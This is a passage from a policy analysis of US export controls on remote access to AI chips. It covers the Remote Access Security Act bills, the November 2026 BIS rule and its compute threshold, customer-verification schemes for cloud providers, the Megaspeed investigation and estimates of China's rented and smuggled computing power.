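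The House bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network, of an item under US jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else. The definition covers both deliberate and negligent access, but only where the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. No one would need a licence under the bill until BIS wrote regulations specifying the items, the customers and the grounds for refusal.

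The Senate version, introduced in December 2025 by Senators McCormick and Wyden, is narrower in most respects. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and only access through IaaS. The covered customers are governments and companies from China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill keeps the examples of dangerous use that the House removed, including training models capable of offensive cyber operations.

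In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) supports the legislation but considers the Senate's definition too narrow. The definition would cover a company that rents bare machines and installs its own training software, but the same company could avoid it by using a managed platform, where the provider supplies the software and the customer supplies the data. IAPS therefore recommends including such platforms. This seems right, since a customer can train the same model on the same chips with either service.

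The House definition is broad enough that it could also cover finished online software, including American AI models. Access to models matters more for cyber-attacks than access to chips, because most known attackers who used AI relied on a model someone else had trained. The government has already tried to control models directly. In 2026 the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter did not make clear whether using a model online counted as an export, according to IAPS, though Anthropic shut off access as if it did. IAPS argues that a carefully limited power over online models would be better than stretching older controls to cover them.

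The House bill has been with the Senate Banking Committee since January. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, an article published by the law firm Freshfields in late July 2026, gave the bill a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. There is no record of a Senate vote since then.

### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS issued its rule without waiting for the Senate. The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations, which makes the export of a chip depend on who will rent it but does not treat renting itself as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services without entirely overturning it.

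A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). Suppliers and data centres have to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from those places.

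Suppose a manufacturer sells 2,000 H100s to a Japanese data centre company. If the manufacturer knows that a Chinese company will rent 1,000 of them, it needs a licence, because 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP. If the Chinese company will rent only 700, the total is about 11.1 million and the sale needs no licence under this section. The customer's location doesn't matter, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo counts as Chinese and a Japanese company's office in Shanghai counts as Japanese.

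The duty continues after the sale. If the Japanese company first rents the chips to a local bank and a year later signs a contract with the Chinese company, the use of the chips has changed, so the data centre's owner or operator must get the licence. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase.

Two other provisions block obvious ways around the rule. Export controls often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this rule does not, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them. BIS also counts "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of two linked data centres.

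It is less clear how a data centre should count chips rented by several unrelated customers. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, none comes near the threshold, but together they exceed it. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the counting method as key issues for public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve restricted customers from the rest.

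Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The penalty is unusual, probably because punishing these operators for past purchases would be legally difficult. They bought their chips and signed their contracts when BIS said that rental was outside its rules, so BIS can more easily restrict their future chip purchases.

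The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which predict what a shopper might buy or which video a user might watch, because BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption is sensible for a retailer, but the chips that run a recommender can generally also train a language model. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the concern about "weaponized disinformation" in the rule, since social media companies use recommenders to choose which posts people see.

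A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be diverted. The Secretary can add more countries. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the supplier files reports. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, these reports must be monthly. Section 744.24 still applies to exempt companies, so an American cloud company can send chips to its Malaysian data centre without a country licence but still needs a licence if the chips will serve a Chinese customer above the threshold.

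The country licences are mainly meant to stop chips being smuggled into China. Rental is a different problem because the chips stay in the data centre. BIS combined measures against both because the same countries can serve as a route for either, and it warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

### Chips inside the United States

The rule does not cover chips that stay inside the United States. It requires a licence only for an export, which takes the chip out of the United States; a reexport, which takes it from one foreign country to another; or an in-country transfer, which the export regulations define as a change of use or user within the same foreign country. An American supplier's delivery to a Virginia data centre is none of these, whoever rents the chip. Stan misses this limit and reports that the rule covers any data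 centre, anywhere, following BIS's statement that the new control applies to data centres "wherever located".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule supports reading it as applying to data centers abroad. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and its background section refers to computing power in "foreign data centers". The bureau said in the press release that it aimed to stop customers from getting round restrictions through third countries. It is unclear whether chips in Virginia would count towards the total for a linked site abroad.

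A Chinese company can rent a large cluster in Virginia, and the provider does not need a licence under section 744.24. Other laws may prevent the rental. An American provider cannot deal freely with a sanctioned company, and Freshfields notes that Americans may need a licence to support certain activities abroad. Neither restriction is a general ban on Chinese customers.

The only compulsory rule so far on renting AI chips applies to machines in other countries. This is strange if the purpose is to prevent cyber-attacks, because the government's concern since 2021 has been foreign attackers using American servers. The 2024 proposal would have required reports on training runs on those servers. The government has more power over machines at home, where investigators can get a court order and a provider can cut off a customer. But it has no general way to know which customers to investigate,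 because the duty to identify them never took effect.

The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap, because the House definition depends on the user's location relative to the item and does not require the item to be abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill would bring some foreign access to computing power in the United States under export controls. The rule has therefore not made the bill redundant.

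### What the threshold means in practice

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic it is twice as fast but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length removes the ambiguity about number formats in President Biden's 2023 order.

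Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, or 95 standard servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 would be enough.

In 16-bit arithmetic, 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second (12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion). The 2023 order set its threshold for a cluster at 10²⁰ operations per second, about 133 times as high. If the chips run at 40% of their peak, they complete 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 10²⁵ in a year. The table uses this speed to show how long a customer at the 12,000,000 TPP threshold would need for the kinds of work an attacker or AI developer might do.

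| Task | Operations | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 on 100 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁹ | about a minute |
| Training on 150 million answers from a stronger model | 7 × 10²² | under three days |
| Training V3 from scratch | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about four months |
| A training run at the 2023 order's threshold | 10²⁶ | over ten years |

The threshold prevents an unlicensed customer from training a leading model at a single site, but it does not stop most of what attackers are known to do with AI. The agents in the PaperCut campaign ran on an open-weight model, which needs one or two servers. A customer just below the threshold could run dozens of copies of such a model, or factor a number the size of RSA-896 in about two weeks, based on the 30 GPU-years that Weis's calculation took.

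A lower threshold would not solve this. To stop a customer from running one large open-weight model, BIS would have to require a licence for a single eight-chip server (about 126,000 TPP). That rule would cover many small companies and university laboratories, and an attacker could still use a hosted model or a stolen account.

The threshold measures computing capacity, whereas the 2023 order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations measured the total computation in a training run. Capacity is easier for a data centre operator to check, because the operator knows how many chips a customer has rented but may not know what the chips are being used for. A capacity threshold also covers inference, and BIS wrote that it wanted to restrict computing power suitable for "training or running" advanced models. However, the threshold doesn't account for how long the chips are rented. A company that rents 700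 H100s for five years gets far more computation than one that rents 1,000 for a week, but only the second is above the threshold.

A customer could also rent just under 760 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of about 7,500 chips. The links between the sites would be too slow to train one model across them easily, so the rule would still limit ordinary pre-training. But the customer could use the separate sites to serve a finished model or to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Matching the 2023 order's cluster of 100,000 H100s would take more than 130 such rentals, which somebody would probably notice.

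The threshold is also strict compared with the Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* reports that one exception in that rule let suppliers send a single recipient chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is imperfect because the exception was for buyers the government considered low-risk, while the new threshold is for companies it distrusts.

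### From malicious customers to company headquarters

In 2024 BIS presented its proposal as a response to cyber-attacks. In the 2026 rule, BIS gave cyber-attacks as only one example of what advanced models could support, alongside weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation.

The 2024 proposal named seven uses of AI, none of them weapons. Weapons give the government a better reason to restrict all of a country's companies, because states build such weapons and can direct companies to help. The term "algorithmic theft" is also new, and it is unclear whether it means stealing a developer's methods or weights, or copying a model by collecting its answers (distillation). Neither requires much computing power, and distillation on the scale of Alibaba's campaign would fall below the threshold.

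The two measures also differ in whom they affect and what they require.

| | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any foreign person | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Machines | Those of US providers, including machines in the United States | Controlled chips outside the United States, whoever owns them |
| What matters | Training a large model that could aid cyber-attacks | Access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, for training or inference |
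| Consequence | A report within 15 days | A licence |
| Grounds for exclusion | A pattern of malicious cyber activity | Refusal of a licence |
| Status | Dormant | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Under the 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence to let a Chinese company train a weather-forecasting model, even if nobody suspects the company of anything, but not to serve a criminal group based in Canada or the Philippines that has carried out attacks for years.

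The headquarters test still has some advantages. A supplier can look up a company's owners more easily than it can judge whether a model might help hackers, and nearly every capable model met the 2024 definition. The test also covers companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the four countries whose state hackers most concern the US government, because all four are in Group D:5. An intelligence service is unlikely to tell a cloud provider its plans, so evidence of malicious use might not appear until the model has been trained.

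But this reasoning is about Chinese companies that might supply models to the Chinese state, and no longer about attackers who rent a cluster. The rule's success therefore depends on whether it slows Chinese AI development, which can't be measured by a fall in attacks launched from American servers.

### Supporters and critics

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). He said it would close a loophole that China had exploited for years, help protect America's lead in AI and keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands", but he did not mention cyber-attacks.

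The best evidence for restricting remote access is the amount of computing power involved. IAPS cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its access to advanced AI computing power by about 60% in 2026. If that estimate is even roughly right, controls that cover only chip sales miss a large part of China's supply. The Institute for Security and Technology calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

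Moolenaar also said that America's most advanced chips are not for sale to China. That is broadly true of the very best chips, but since January the government has been willing to license sales of the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100. The institute warns that these sales add to China's stock of high-end chips and make the policy harder to enforce. The sales also weaken the argument that a company should not be able to rent what it cannot buy. A supporter can reply that BIS treats buying and renting such chips alike, since a Chinese company now needs the government's permission for either.

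Critics in Washington worry that the controls would harm American companies. In *AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, accepts that limits on remote access would probably hold back adversaries' military technology and AI, but expects them to limit innovation in the United States as well. In *Beyond Chips*, it also questions whether such controls would be effective in the long term. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply more strongly to the House bill, which could cover almost any online service, than to a rule limited to large rentals of particular chips.

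Other objections concern how the government made the rule. BIS filed the 132-page document on 16 November, three days before it took effect, without first asking for comments, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. The speed was partly justified, because a long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to rent as much computing power as they could before the rule began. But the gap had existed openly since 2022, so BIS had plenty of time to consult on the threshold.

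The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and BIS issued it at their direction. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This raises the question of how much the bureau's own specialists contributed to the technical choices, though unusual authorship does not make a rule bad. Those specialists will have to answer suppliers' questions and decide on licences.

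The rule may also face a legal challenge. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies. A data centre that relied on the three advisory opinions could fairly object if BIS now treated its earlier rentals as violations. It could also quote Senator McCormick, who said when promoting his bill that "the Bureau of Industry and Security has no authority to require a license" for remote access. BIS has a good answer for new chips, because it clearly has the power to set conditions on exports, but its position is weaker for chips that were already abroad and rented out before the rule.

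The rule's strictness will depend on how BIS decides licence applications, which it will review case by case. BIS has not said that it will normally refuse them. If it approves most applications, the rule will mainly give the government information about large Chinese rentals abroad, much as the 2024 proposal would have done for foreign training runs on American providers' machines. If it refuses most, the rule will effectively ban large rentals to Chinese companies outside the United States. Its decisions on existing contracts, which need licences by 17 February 2027, should give the first indication of its approach.

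## Verifying customers and recognising a training run

The dormant 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule both depend on verifying who a cloud customer is. The 2024 proposal would also have required providers to recognise when a customer was training a large model. A provider can hardly overlook a very large training run, but a customer with enough money to pay for one can also hide who is behind it.

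### What a provider can see

A provider collects a lot of data just to bill customers and keep its machines running. It knows how many chips a customer has rented, of what type and for how long. It can measure how much electricity the machines use and how much data passes between them and out to the internet. It also has the customer's name and means of payment, though these may be false.

The provider does not normally see the customer's code or data, and it cannot tell a model's purpose from the electricity used, because a model that forecasts the weather and one that finds software flaws may use the same chips in much the same way. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a provider cannot currently verify what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the code and data. They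 hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else.

A cloud provider sees more of a customer's work on a managed platform, where the provider supplies the training software. When a customer rents whole physical machines, the provider may see little more than external measurements, such as power use and network traffic.

The amount of computation is the easiest thing to check. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days, or 3.6 million chip-hours. At the chip's 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the customer can perform at most 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. The provider can therefore rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations from the invoice alone. The actual total is less certain. At 40% of peak it would be about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than DeepSeek needed to train V3, but the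 chips may have stood idle for half the month.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use the same chips but produce different patterns of network traffic and power use. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips exchange results after every step, so traffic between the machines comes in regular bursts, and power use rises and falls across the whole cluster at once. This pattern continues day and night for weeks. Inference for a public service is busier when users are awake, and each request occupies only a small group of chips.

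| Signal | Training a large model | Serving a model to users |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | Thousands, steadily, for weeks | Varies with demand |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in regular bursts across the cluster | Mostly within small groups |
| Traffic with the internet | Little once the data is loaded | A constant exchange of requests and answers |
| Power use | High, with swings that are synchronised | Follows the number of requests |

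Some legitimate work blurs these differences. A company that runs a finished model over millions of stored documents keeps its chips busy all night without any users. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts, which looks like inference, and adjusting the weights. A customer could also disguise a training run, for instance by adding meaningless work to smooth out the power use, though it would pay for the extra chip-hours.

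Heim and colleagues say that billing and basic hardware data "likely" make it possible to develop ways of classifying workloads, but they list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), by Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert, gives the general idea some experimental support. They used the power consumption of a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to identify which programs were running, with precision and recall of up to 95%. But they tested only scientific test programs on one rack, not attempts to disguise a training run across thousands of chips.

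Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms, because reportable training runs are rare. If a provider has 1,000 large workloads, ten of which are reportable, a test that is right 95% of the time would flag nine or ten of the reportable ones and about 50 of the others. Only about one flag in six would be correct. This is tolerable if the provider responds to each flag by phoning a major customer, but not if it responds by cutting the customer off.

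### From bank customers to computing customers

Microsoft and some AI researchers had already suggested know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI computing when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out a detailed scheme modelled on banking rules. Providers would verify customers whose total computing operations exceeded a threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The threshold would be measured in operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. The government would raise or lower the threshold as training methods improved.

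Egan and Heim argued against banning Chinese customers from the cloud altogether, because a provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and shut off access at any time, while a chip cannot be recalled once it is sold. They suggested refusing large amounts of computing power only to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Shutting off access works while a training run is under way, but it does not recover the finished weights once the customer has copied them.

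A year later Heim and colleagues proposed a broader role for providers as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They compared this with the duties of airlines, which have to check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Providers would help secure models against theft, keep records of large-scale use, verify what customers told the government, and in some cases cut off those who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues also wanted records on American customers who used computing power at the frontier, because a dangerous model could be developed in the United States too.

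The US government has used some of these ideas and changed others. Egan and Heim wanted to avoid burdening developers outside frontier AI, but the 2024 proposal would have required identity checks on foreign customers of every size. Their scheme also excluded inference, which the 2026 rule covers.

More recent proposals rely less on the provider. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list KYC as one of eleven mechanisms, along with a global register of chips and limits built into the hardware. They would also check where chips are after a sale. They argue for the ability to halt dangerous training worldwide, which goes well beyond anything Washington has proposed, and some of the hardware they would need does not exist yet. But tracking chips addresses a weakness in the earlier scheme, which assumes that the company running the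 data centre is honest.

### Hiding the customer or the work

A front company can pass an identity check with genuine documents. The provider confirms that the company exists and that its directors are who they say they are, but not who is paying them. Ownership can run through several countries, some of which do not publish it, and it can change the day after the check. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence duty in the 2026 rule depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. A supplier deceived by a convincing front company may therefore not have broken any rule, provided it did not ignore obvious warning signs.

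When a customer rents chips through a reseller, the cloud provider may not know who the customer is but may still be able to recognise a training run. If a reseller rents 2,000 chips from an American provider, for example, the provider can measure their power use and traffic and ask the reseller who is responsible for them. A customer can hide the size of a training run by dividing it among several providers. Each provider may know who the customer is but sees only its own share of the computation. If five providers each handled 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 10²⁶, and nobody would notice unless the providers compared records. Egan and Heim recommended such cooperation and asked the government to publish guidance on how competitors could share the information without breaking antitrust law.

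Splitting an ordinary training run is inefficient, so front companies are a more serious problem than splitting when the customer is large. They work just as well when the customer keeps all the chips in one building.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, has become the main test of these checks. It is itself the provider, unlike the customers in the research proposals.

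Officials have disclosed fairly little. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing signs of possible chip diversion. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. It has announced no charges against the company.

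On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which means it will presume against granting them licences. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes Commerce's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. Commerce does not say in the rule that any diversion took place.

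Megaspeed is under investigation on suspicion of sending some of the chips on to China, not simply for renting them to Chinese companies. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* explained in 2025 that serving customers in China remotely from Malaysia and Indonesia was "not necessarily illegal", though it could be if Megaspeed was acting on behalf of a Chinese company. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have continued elsewhere, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, and Malaysia is making its own inquiries.

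Several reports support the suspicion without proving it. American officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres could account for, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. In late 2024 inspectors in Malaysia reportedly found Nvidia servers still in their crates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*. This is odd for a company that rents out chips, because idle chips lose value quickly. But data centres are sometimes finished late, after the equipment has arrived.

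The most detailed figures come from Bloomberg, as reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg found from Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Even if each were no faster than an H100, that is 23 times the number that now requires a licence. Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed equipment.

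Nvidia said in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, and a month later that it had checked more warehouses. It has not explained the two operators' answers. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Huang left in August 2025. US officials also suspect her of spying for China. Beijing calls that accusation "groundless" in The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Neither the joint statement nor the stated reason for the listing mentions cyber-attacks.

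It was hard to tell who was behind Megaspeed. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that the company split in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese games company with state-backed investors. Megaspeed then bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. The joint statement calls Huang the chief executive, but Nvidia's top lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" in the company as she claimed.

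A supplier's refusal to sell may also have little effect further down the supply chain. Nvidia's chips go to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which sell the finished machines to data centres directly or through intermediaries. In 2024 Nvidia asked both companies to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that those customers still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). How the GB300s reached Megaspeed is still unclear.

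The workload signals would have been little use here, because crated chips produce no traffic and Megaspeed, if it was hiding something, was unlikely to report it. Trade records and visits to buildings were more informative, because thousands of AI servers are hard to move without leaving paperwork. That favours chip registers and location checks over a system that relies on the data centre's own reports.

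The affair also shows that the government may not act against a company it suspects. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 but did not list it until its chief executive's relationship with Nvidia's head became a public scandal. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had put off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for similar reasons. A scheme that refused large amounts of computing power only to listed companies, as Egan and Heim suggested, would have allowed all of these companies to obtain it while they were unlisted.

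Listing the right name can be difficult too. Reuters reports that one of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary. The rule does not mention Alibaba, so a provider that searched it for that name would not find Apex. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

### What banks have achieved with KYC

Banks have to identify their customers, watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the authorities. They have done so for decades under international standards, with heavy fines for failure, so their record probably overstates what cloud providers could manage.

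That record is poor when judged by the money recovered. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. The figure is old and rough, and it does not count crimes that the checks deterred or convictions that bank records helped to secure. Customer records could help considerably in cloud computing cases, where investigators often start with only an IP address.

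The checks are also expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools and so would benefit from a high estimate, put the cost of financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion a year in 2024. Cloud providers would spend far less, because there are far fewer of them and they would not have to examine every payment.

An experiment with shell companies is more relevant to front companies that rent chips. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe posing as consultants and emailing thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, asking for one whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, although international standards required it. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than those in rich countries such as the United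 States. Some countries have since tightened their rules, but a cloud provider that checks who owns a customer still relies on the checks made by whoever registered the company.

A bank checking a payment can also ask the bank at the other end, which has usually identified its own customer, but a cloud provider that sees 5,000 busy chips has no second institution to ask.

### Large customers and small accounts

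The practical case for checks is much stronger for training customers than for customers renting ordinary servers, mainly because there are so few training customers. Heim and colleagues aimed their scheme at workloads costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A provider that spent 40 hours investigating each of 50 such customers would need 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. In those 40 hours, the provider could read the company's accounts, visit its office and ask who is paying. Most large customers expect to negotiate a contract anyway.

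A provider that opens a million small accounts a year cannot do any of this. Spending twenty minutes on each would take 333,000 hours, a year's work for more than 160 people, so software has to make nearly all the decisions. Suppose that one account in a thousand belongs to an attacker, and that the software catches half of these and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It would stop 500 attackers and turn away or delay about 10,000 honest customers. The provider would have to deal with their complaints, and some would go to another provider.

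The attacker also needs only one account, which is enough for a relay or a command server. If a check stops nine in ten false applications, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one account. The attacker can also avoid the check by using a stolen account. Someone who wants to train a large model, by contrast, gains little from a single small account and would need the provider to trust them with thousands of chips, probably for months.

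Large customers are hard to verify because a state-backed company can hire real directors and pay its bills on time to appear legitimate, and a provider may not check closely when a customer is worth $50 million a year. The government can reduce the temptation to overlook deception with penalties and its own inspections. Such inspections are feasible for a few dozen data centre contracts but not for a million small servers.

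## Where restricted customers turn, and what the restriction costs

Chinese companies probably rent about a third of the computing power they use for AI. Refusing them large rentals would hurt them less because they have substitutes, though most are worse than renting. The restriction also costs American suppliers and Southeast Asian countries money. Several measures aimed directly at attackers could work sooner than the restriction.

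### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody has a reliable count of China's computing power. The most detailed estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The estimate converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed with that of an Nvidia H100, then adds up the results.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | Likely range |
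|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws a plausible size for each known project, then adds an allowance for undiscovered projects. A cluster in Johor, Malaysia, linked to ByteDance and the American company Oracle, affects the result most. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say. In a second analysis, ChinaTalk worked backwards from what Chinese models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million in total, but it acknowledges that both estimates could be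 wrong in ways that happen to match.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents, and King thinks it is probably close to the lower figure. The upper limit is the total on the market between 2022 and 2025, about 20 million, minus chips that are not for rent. The lower limit, which IAPS also cites, is based on reported deals.

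### What they do with it

The known rentals are large. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Tan (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s, about 45 times the amount that now requires a licence. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips from the same Blackwell generation in Indonesia for financial and scientific AI.

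Tan considers INF Tech's cluster big enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too small to train a new one. It is too small to train the very largest models, but if its chips were B200s running at 40% of peak, it could train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in about 18 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about a year and a half.

Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre, but the chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with one another, and the developer only has to send in the training data and copy out the weights. People in the data centre business told the magazine Caijing that many Chinese companies train abroad and run the finished models at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). In July 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused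 Moonshot of training on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand.

The November 2026 rule may reverse this pattern. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an article by the research firm of that name, says Chinese developers may now train their models at home and run them overseas. That would fit the rule's threshold, because small, separate rentals for inference can stay below it.

### Chinese-made and smuggled chips

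Huawei makes more than three quarters of China's domestic supply of AI chips, measured by computing power. It is unclear how much of their advertised speed the chips deliver in practice. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using them delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and DeepSeek's existing models still ran mostly on Western hardware.

China's factories may also be able to produce fewer chips than its current stock suggests. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, says that Huawei stockpiled restricted components before controls took effect, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than three million advanced chip dies for Chinese companies, sometimes in breach of US rules.

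Beijing is already pushing hard for China to develop its own chips. It has told state-funded data centres not to use foreign AI chips, according to eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers*, and most large data centres in China have had some state funding. Critics of a rental ban warn that it will push China to develop its own chips faster. A ban may add to the pressure, but removing it would probably not persuade Beijing to depend on Nvidia.

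Restricted customers can also turn to smuggled chips, which Washington would like even less. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that investigators and journalists say went missing, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by each seller's likely sales. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were new and powerful.

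In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis give a larger figure still. They say more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and the rest of the server, that would be roughly a million H100s, and more in H100-equivalents if many are newer models. Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China, because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it shipped them. The mismatch includes ordinary servers, so it does not directly measure smuggled AI chips. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is hard to check because SemiAnalysis sells its full data to subscribers.

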